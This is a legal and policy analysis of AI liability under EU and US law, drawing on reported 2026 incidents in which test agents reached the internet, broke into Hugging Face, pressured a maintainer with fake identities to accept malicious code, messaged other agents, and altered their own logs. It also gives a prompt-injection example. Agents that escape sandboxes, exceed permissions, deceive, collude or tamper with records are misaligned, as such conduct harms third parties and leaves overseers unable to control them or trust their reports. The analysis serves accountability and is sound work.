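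The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the developer. If the maker of a companion app orders a model that keeps users talking for as long as possible, and a user becomes seriously ill, the developer could argue that it supplied what the maker ordered. In Florida, following that order could count against the developer as substantial participation in the product's design.

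### When a fine-tuner becomes the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines first whether a modification is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the directive treats a modification as substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing hazard or increases the risk.

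This fallback test does not depend on computing power, unlike the Commission's main criterion for general-purpose models, so a fine-tune that uses little of it could meet the test. For example, a fine-tuner might turn a general model into an adviser on medicines and unintentionally make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

The line between substantial and insubstantial modifications will still be difficult to draw. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses a list from Hacker and Holweg that classes minor fine-tuning and standing instructions as insubstantial, and extensive fine-tuning or jailbreaking as substantial. The paper objects that this only shifts the uncertainty, since someone must still decide which fine-tuning is minor. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) identifies a deeper problem in product safety law, which assumes that products change in separate steps, whereas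 agents may adapt continuously.

The manufacturer's control affects whether liability moves to the fine-tuner. A developer that sells fine-tuning through its own API authorises the modification, so it arguably keeps control and remains liable for a defect that the customer's training introduces. The customer may also be liable if it sells the fine-tuned model under its own name.

An open-weights licence usually authorises everyone to modify the model. If this counted as consent, a commercial developer would have control over every fine-tune of its weights, including those it had never heard of. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended that. A court could reason that a general licence, like a technical connection, only makes a change possible and so does not amount to consent. But the recital that limits consent in this way covers added components, and no recital does the same for modifications.

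A fine-tuner that becomes the manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence suits a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag better than it suits a neural network, since full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the original and modified models would probably provide the best evidence.

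### Later defects and missing updates

A manufacturer is normally not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. This limit is sensible for a product like a kettle, which the manufacturer cannot repair once it is in the customer's home. The maker of an AI product can often fix defects after sale, so the directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software, a connected service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

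Suppose a company releases a home agent in January 2027 that resists every known form of prompt injection. In June, researchers publish a new attack. The company could update the agent but does nothing, and in September an attacker uses the new method to make the agent delete a family's photographs. The company cannot defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe in January, because it could have supplied an update. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the company's liability to the family.

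The result would be different if the company had issued the update and the family had not installed it. The recitals exclude liability when installation is beyond the manufacturer's control, and a court can reduce compensation if the victim's negligence contributed to the damage. This should help a developer that publishes corrected weights but cannot install them on other people's computers.

The directive makes the manufacturer liable if the lack of an update leaves a product unsafe, though it does not require anyone to provide updates. This liability could encourage a company to give up its ability to update a product, much as a knowledge test can encourage a company not to look for problems. The incentive is probably weak for hosted products, which the supplier needs to maintain anyway. It may be stronger for a commercial developer of open weights that wants to stop supporting an old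 model.

### The state of scientific knowledge

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This depends on the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company knew. A company therefore cannot use this defence simply because it never tested its model and did not know about the defect.

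This defence will probably be hard to use for known weaknesses in AI. Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. A manufacturer might argue that it knew of this tendency but could not have found the specific question that produced a dangerous answer. That argument would be more persuasive if extensive testing had missed the problem than if a short set of safety questions would have revealed it.

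The recitals refer to what was discoverable throughout the period in which a product stays within the manufacturer's control. A company that still updates its agent cannot rely only on what scientists knew when the agent was launched.

Member states may keep existing rules that exclude this defence and add exclusions for specific types of products. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. A person harmed by an undiscoverable flaw could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

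### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present the material in an understandable form, which is important when the evidence is a huge file of model logs. Defendants can also ask for evidence from claimants, such as a record of what the user typed.

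The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that type typically cause such damage.

Another presumption, which may be the most useful in AI cases, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

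Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this last presumption easier to invoke. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows that, because the directive generally prohibits member states from giving victims either more or less protection than it does.

### Shared liability and recourse

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they cannot limit their liability to the victim through terms of use. A company that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. Each company's knowledge may matter again at this stage. For example, a developer that had warned the product's manufacturer about a flaw would have a good argument for paying a smaller share.

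Under the directive, a manufacturer that uses another company's software component can agree by contract not to seek recourse from that company if it was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. The company's size at the time of the accident is irrelevant, so a start-up could keep this protection for an early model after becoming much larger. The agreement does not change the victim's rights, but it leaves the product's manufacturer to bear the cost of a defect in someone else's model.

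### Which damage counts

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data. Januschewsky notes that it also removes the €500 that victims previously had to bear for property damage. But it does not cover many of the harms that AI systems cause.

| Harm | Covered, if a defect caused it? |
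|---|---|
| A chatbot makes a user's depression worse | Yes, if doctors recognise the harm |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a company's client records | No, because the data are professional |
| A search summary falsely accuses someone of fraud | No, not for the damage to reputation alone |
| Hiring software discriminates against an applicant | No |
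| An agent makes a bad investment | No, because the loss is purely financial |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the last limit with JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the directive would not change that. People whose harm the directive excludes need another claim, for example under contract, data protection or discrimination law.

### Free models in paid products

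The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software in an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial, and so does asking for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

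Some open-weight licences may not qualify as open source because they forbid certain uses. This may not matter much for a university or a hobbyist, since a manufacturer is liable only for products that it supplies or first uses in the course of a commercial activity. A company that publishes weights for free to attract customers to its paid hosting service is a harder case. The directive can cover free products, so a court would have to decide whether the release was part of the company's business.

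*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that cloud providers, platform hosts and fine-tuning services that distribute open-weight models commercially would be liable for defective safety features. This seems too broad for hosts, because the Directive's recitals confirm that a platform acting only as an intermediary keeps its exemption under the Digital Services Act.

A company that builds a non-commercial model into a paid product is liable for the model's defects, and the model's developer is not. Suppose a university publishes a speech model free of charge, and a company uses it in a device that reminds elderly people to take their medicine. If the model mishears "stop" as "repeat" and a user takes a second dose, the user can sue the company. The company cannot use the directive's right of recourse against the university, because that right applies only against other parties liable under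 the directive. The company therefore has a strong reason to test free models before using them.

### Choosing defendants by control

This makes it fairly simple for the victim to find a defendant. The name on the product will often be enough, and the victim does not have to discover whether the weights, the fine-tuning or the scaffold caused the problem. The claim hardly depends on what any of these companies actually knew.

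The directive's idea of control is partly artificial. A small company "controls" a rented model because it chose to put the model in its product, even though it cannot retrain it. Liability still gives the company a reason to take useful precautions, such as testing the model, choosing another supplier and buying insurance. Whether the cost reaches the developer, who could correct the flaw for everyone, depends on recourse, which may fail if the developer has no money or the contract protects it.

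The directive works least well when a deployer makes the decisive mistake. Suppose a care home buys an agent and, against the vendor's instructions, lets it change residents' medication without a nurse's approval. The care home controls the agent's permissions, but it is not a manufacturer unless changing them counts as a substantial modification. The vendor is liable only if the agent was defective, perhaps because the vendor should have foreseen and prevented such use. Otherwise, an injured resident must sue the care home under national law and usually prove fault.

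### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help with claims like the resident's. It would have kept fault as a condition of liability but made such claims easier to prove. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. The proposal also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation, so victims would not always have had to prove it themselves. Unlike the Product Liability Directive, it could have helped in claims against deployers.

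The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, and did so formally that October. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The announcement came soon after the US vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the decision.

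Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive, arguing that it would have led to different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). Parliament's consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" that would leave AI liability to 27 national systems, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

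The proposal would have let each country keep its own definition of fault, but withdrawing it leaves those differences in place without common rules on evidence. An EU regulation, which applies directly in every member country, could avoid more of these differences. The think tank CEPS argued for one in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025).

A July 2025 study for Parliament warned that withdrawal would probably fragment the law, but described the original proposal as even worse than no legislation (MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study*, 2025). It recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems instead. Strict liability would help the care home's resident more than an easier way to prove fault, provided the new rules covered deployers as well as manufacturers.

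The Commission has not proposed a replacement. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said national governments had been reluctant to accept the old proposal, and pointed to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive as existing protection. In an interview a few days before the debate, Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims, who may still be unable to prove fault or causation when an AI system acts autonomously (cited in Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

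## Autonomous agents: the Hugging Face and UK AI Security Institute incidents

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, and later at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, attacked people and computer systems outside the tests. Nobody at either organisation had told the agents to do this. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, whereas AISI deployed a model that Anthropic had developed.

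### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the trouble, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off some of its usual product safeguards to learn what the models could do without them.

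OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the 898 tasks included 198 that no model has solved. Agents that got stuck often looked for the answers elsewhere. From 8 July, some of them reached the internet by exploiting an internal server that supplied software packages, and they inferred that Hugging Face might store the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, starting with login credentials that users had left exposed online, and copied four private code repositories. The agents also left each other messages on the package server, a use OpenAI had not intended.

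Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI began to investigate its agents, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were dealing with the same stolen credentials.

### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month AISI gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It deliberately connected them to the internet, partly so they could download tools, and disabled the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

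In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and it stopped every run within an hour. It found no evidence that the activity caused harm.

### Who set the limits and who knew

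| | Hugging Face incident | AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task and permissions | OpenAI | AISI |
| Switched off safeguards | OpenAI | AISI, as a testing partner the developers trusted |
| Could stop the run | OpenAI | AISI; perhaps Anthropic, if it had noticed |
| Earlier signs of the tendency | Similar conduct inside OpenAI in May, June and early July | Earlier incidents with Claude models; OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July |
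| Learned of the attack | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | AISI on 28 July, Anthropic apparently afterwards |

OpenAI had the clearest warnings. By 26 May agents in training had reached the internet through the package server, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of the server. The company took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again.

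Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. In several training tasks, agents earned a reward after getting around their restrictions. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Redwood Research, one of two outside groups that studied the agents' behaviour, did not verify OpenAI's report and thought some of the information OpenAI redacted was important. But the decisions of 27 June and 7 July reflect badly on OpenAI, so it had little reason to invent them.

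Anthropic's knowledge is harder to establish. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during another evaluator's tests. The oldest dates from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic disclosed the other three on 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its runs. Anthropic therefore had records of similar behaviour six months before AISI's test, but probably did not know everything they contained.

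OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident four days before AISI's Mythos 5 agents began to misbehave, so AISI had a public warning. That left little time to redesign the test, and the incidents differed in that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox, while AISI's had internet access from the start. However, AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

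### A known tendency and an unknown act

No one at OpenAI, AISI or Anthropic seems to have known about the attacks while they were happening. If liability required actual knowledge of a specific illegal act, as the EU hosting rules often do, all three organisations would have a good defence. By the time anyone could have sent OpenAI a notice, its agents had already copied Hugging Face's code.

By 5 July, however, OpenAI staff had linked the problem to a particular test and server, which is much more specific than knowing that its models sometimes misbehave. They did not know which outside company might be affected, but they hardly needed to know that to pause the test. If a court applied a constructive knowledge test, what the staff knew would probably be enough to require closer supervision.

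OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize how significant the agents' messages were, although other employees had seen them. This should not help OpenAI much. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, because otherwise a company could benefit from poor internal communication.

The case that Anthropic should have known is weaker, because it depends on how many old transcripts a developer has to search. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This shows that a large search was possible, but not that a reasonable company would have conducted one before it had any sign of trouble. The lack of an earlier sign will be a less convincing excuse next time.

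### Control that the deployer gave up

Anyone who deploys an agent gives up some control over its individual actions, and OpenAI and AISI gave up more than most for their tests. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time, so nobody could approve or block each action.

But both deployers still controlled the permissions and could stop the runs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the scaffold and instructions from its commercial products. This suggests that the deployer's choices mattered a great deal, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in the finding because it wants customers to trust those products.

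Testers have a good reason to switch off safeguards, since criminals may find ways around them, but that reason doesn't justify letting the agent contact anyone on the internet. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that internet access was deliberate at AISI but accidental at the other evaluator. The distinction is fair, but it does not make the deployer solely responsible for the AISI incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) treats the incident as evidence about the model as well, and AISI (2026) considers failures in the model's alignment a contributing cause.

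The best evidence of a flaw in the model comes from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models.

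Either organisation could therefore have made the attack less likely. AISI could have restricted the agent's internet access or told it not to involve outsiders, and Anthropic could perhaps have trained the model to respect such limits more reliably. Both meet the control test, but the test gives no way to compare their shares of responsibility. There are good reasons to give AISI the larger share, because its precautions would have been simpler and only AISI knew the details of the evaluation.

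### Intent under American hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Its central offences require someone to intentionally access a computer without permission, or to intentionally damage one. A person who broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would clearly have broken this law. But a court cannot convict an AI agent, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the break-in.

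Some of the Act's offences cover damage that the defendant caused recklessly or even by accident, but the access that led to the damage must still be intentional. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-spreading program had disabled computers across the early internet. The student had intended the program to enter those computers, though not to disable them, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents.

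A prosecutor's argument that OpenAI was wilfully blind would not fit the facts well. Wilful blindness would mean that OpenAI believed a break-in was highly likely and deliberately avoided finding out, but OpenAI investigated the alerts and fixed the weaknesses it found. Even if proved, wilful blindness is a substitute for knowledge, and the Act requires intent.

The Act allows some victims to sue for damages, but Hugging Face would face the same problem with intent. The Act also doesn't allow such suits over negligently designed software. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid both obstacles, but California courts rarely let a business recover purely financial losses for negligence. Hugging Face also couldn't use the EU's Product Liability Directive, because it is a company.

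In Britain, the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 similarly requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. It seems right to reserve criminal punishment for people who mean to break in. The gap is in civil law, where a company that received several warnings may owe nothing to the business its agents attacked, much as Cox owed the record companies nothing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

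On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two state laws that do not require an intent to hack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or obstructs the public.

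California alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to finish a task, yet tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give investigators the details.

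The state relies on OpenAI's knowledge of a tendency and its control over the test. It does not claim that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face as it happened. If the case reaches judgment, it could help settle whether knowledge of a tendency is enough.

The claim about misleading statements may be the easiest to prove, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with how it ran its tests, without deciding who is responsible for an agent's choices. But this claim works only against companies that made such promises, and it could encourage other companies to say less about safety.

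Public nuisance law could apply more widely. In California, a defendant can be liable for a hazard it created or helped create, even if it no longer controls the hazard. In 2017 an appeals court upheld liability against companies that, decades earlier, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The same reasoning might apply to a developer that publishes dangerous weights and then cannot recall them. It fits OpenAI less well, because the company was trying to contain its agents, not promoting a dangerous use.

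OpenAI could also argue that the danger has passed because it shut down the model and rebuilt parts of its systems. California answers that similar attacks have become known since July, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the return of money people lost and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. That is very little for OpenAI, so the injunction probably matters more.

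OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it does not help OpenAI on foreseeability. If every laboratory has seen agents behave this way, it is harder for any of them to argue that the behaviour was unforeseeable.

Four advocacy groups have brought a broader case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. The groups allege that these developers know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders. Such warnings are good evidence of general awareness, but weak evidence of what a developer knew about a particular test or flaw.

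### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. The statute therefore covers fine-tuners and deployers as well as developers. Air Canada had made a similar argument about its chatbot in *Moffatt*.

AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that its agent's own decision broke the chain of causation, as an unforeseeable crime by a stranger sometimes does. Without this rule, OpenAI could argue that it had set a task in a sandbox and that the agents had decided to attack Hugging Face.

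The statute leaves other defences available, including disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable and blaming another party. In practice, the permitted and prohibited arguments can be very close. A company may not argue that the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that nobody could have expected an agent to do such a thing. OpenAI would find the second argument difficult to make after its experience in June and early July.

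AB 316's effect on the attorney general's case is uncertain because the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the state is suing on behalf of the public. The statute would apply more clearly if Hugging Face sued.

AB 316 also does not divide responsibility between developers and deployers. If the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had suffered a loss and sued in California, neither AISI nor Anthropic could have blamed the model's autonomy, but each could have blamed the other. AISI might also have claimed the immunity that US law gives foreign governments. Pending US bills, including the AI Agent Accountability Act, address the division more directly.

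### AI agents and the law of agency

The law of agency governs people who act on behalf of others, called principals. If an employee injures someone in the course of their work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it was careful and knew nothing about the act. Noam Kolt, a law professor, uses this law to analyse AI agents in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think companies should be responsible for their AI agents much as they are for the people who work for them.

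This approach would make liability simpler to decide in both incidents. Courts commonly ask whether an employee was acting at least partly for the employer's purposes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find answers to the tasks OpenAI had set, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to complete the challenge. OpenAI and AISI would therefore be liable as employers, without proof that they knew about the attacks or could have prevented them.

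Agency law might supply the missing knowledge, since it generally treats what an agent learns at work as known to the principal. But it is hard to tell what a model knows. In the simulated tests, Mythos 5's reasons for attacking conflicted with its direct answers about harm. A court would have to decide which to attribute to AISI, and perhaps neither explains why the model attacked.

The first objection is that agency is a relationship between persons who agree to it. An AI system cannot legally agree to anything, and it has no money to pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. These points are a serious obstacle to calling an AI system a legal agent, but a less serious one to holding companies liable for their AI agents in the way employers are liable for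 their employees. A legislature could make companies pay for their AI agents' wrongs without treating the software as a person.

The analogy also risks helping defendants. A company is usually not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, because it doesn't control how the contractor works. A deployer could argue that a highly autonomous AI agent is more like a contractor than an employee. Giving the agent more freedom would then reduce the deployer's liability. Any rule based on agency law would have to exclude this argument. AB 316 may already do so in California.

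Kolt's own doubts are about supervision. People who delegate work usually rely on pay, monitoring and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit to keep their agents honest. These methods may not work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. This is a good reason not to expect agency law to make AI agents behave better, but a weaker reason against making deployers pay for harm, because a deployer that expects to pay can still limit the agent's permissions.

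The approach works least well when the developer and deployer are separate. AISI set the task, so it would be the principal. Anthropic would be more like a company that lends a worker to another business, and in such cases courts often ask who was directing the work at the time. That would again be AISI, even if a flaw in the model was partly to blame. The victim could get compensation under agency law, but AISI would need a different legal claim to recover anything from Anthropic.

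### When agents from several providers interact

The Hugging Face incident was hard to reconstruct even though one company ran all the agents. There were hundreds of them, according to California. On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of login credentials and posted them where agents in other runs could use them. On 19 July a different experimental model regained administrator access to OpenAI's server by using material that earlier agents had left behind. An agent can therefore contribute to an attack that happens after its own run has ended.

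In a similar incident at AISI, one agent left public messages on the software platform GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts it had created. If these agents had belonged to different companies, each company would have had only part of the record.

Suppose one company's shopping agent finds a hotel employee's password and posts it on a public page. A second company's agent uses the password to enter the hotel's booking system, and a third company's agent copies the guests' details. No company knew about the others' agents or controlled the whole sequence. If each company answers only for its own agent, the first will say that its agent only posted text.

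Joint and several liability would help the hotel if it could show that each company had wrongfully contributed to the same harm. But the hotel sees only an intruder using a valid password, and may not be able to tell which companies were involved.

A California case from 1948, *Summers v. Tice*, offers a partial solution. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, who could not prove whose shot had hit him. The state's Supreme Court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. A court could similarly require AI companies to show that their agents did not cause the harm, which seems fair because the companies have the logs. The rule works less well if some of the companies took proper care, or if the victim cannot find them all.

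The logs may be incomplete or unreliable. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records, though it says this did not affect the logs its monitors used. A deployer would need to keep records where its agent cannot change them. A victim would also need a way to trace an agent to its deployer, such as an identifier that the agent must present when it connects to another company's system. But an agent that uses a stolen password and an anonymity network is unlikely to present one.

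## US bills that divide liability between developers and deployers

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its AI agent, but it does not specify whether the developer or the deployer should pay. Four proposals before the US Congress and a model bill from an advocacy group would do so for at least some kinds of harm.

None of the five proposals is law. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025, and Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act that September. Both bills went to Senate committees. The other three proposals date from July to October 2026. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

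### Whether existing law is enough

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under current law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). President Trump has said that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

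There is a reasonable case for this view, because courts can apply old rules to new technology without waiting for Congress, as the Florida court did in *Garcia*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices were possible grounds for suing over agents' attacks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). But he also thought the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, and he encouraged Congress to make developers strictly liable.

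Lawyers disagree about how serious the problem of intent is. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said in an interview for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) that he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks the Act can apply to rogue agents, because the student's program in *Morris* also spread without further direction. Unlike OpenAI, however, the student intended the break-ins.

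Another lawyer, Elimu Kajunju, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could claim not to have known they might. This is a persuasive argument that later companies would know about the risk. But Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a company may know that its agents sometimes break into computers without knowing about a particular break-in as it happens.

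Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that current law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Weil calls for legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). His warning best fits purely financial harm to a business such as Hugging Face. The gap is much smaller when an agent physically injures someone, because negligence and product liability are available.

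Even where current law gives the victim a claim, it may not identify the right defendant. Bessent's word "creators" suggests the developer, but in *Moffatt* the airline paid for its chatbot's mistake, and nobody established who had built the model. Eastland notes that few precedents address who pays for a rogue agent, and that both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

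Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make developers and "operators", roughly the deployers, criminally and civilly liable when agents hack.

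Press accounts differ on what mental state the bill would require of the operator. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes an operator who knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. Roll Call reports that Hawley planned to cover reckless deployment, which would not require the operator to know that an attack was coming.

The difference between recklessness and knowledge could decide whether the bill applies to the incidents that led to it. Recklessness usually means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI did this when it resumed its cyber tests two days after finding that something had taken over an internal server. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI knew its agents would attack anyone.

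葉 reports a different rule for developers, who would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Developers of leading models routinely test them for hacking ability, so few could deny knowing about it. Knowledge of an ability is also easier to prove than knowledge of a tendency, because a test can show that a model is able to exploit a flaw even if it has never done so without being asked.

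Most disputes would therefore be about the safeguards. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Anthropic had filters against cyberattacks but trusted the institute to switch them off. A court might find that arrangement reasonable for a government tester but not for an ordinary customer.

The reported provisions contain no separate rule for open weights. If anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, a court might decide that the safeguards were never reasonable, and the bill would then discourage developers from publishing models that are good at hacking. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and transparency.

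A "should have known" standard is harder to justify for crimes because it is a form of negligence, which American criminal law seldom punishes, and Murphy wants executives to face possible prison sentences. The standard seems better suited to civil claims, with criminal penalties only for developers that knowingly or recklessly release a dangerous agent.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Durbin and Hawley's bill would treat AI systems as products. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

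The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let a claimant sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. To prove careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A court could also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, which would help people who cannot inspect the model. The developer would be strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if it had taken all possible care.

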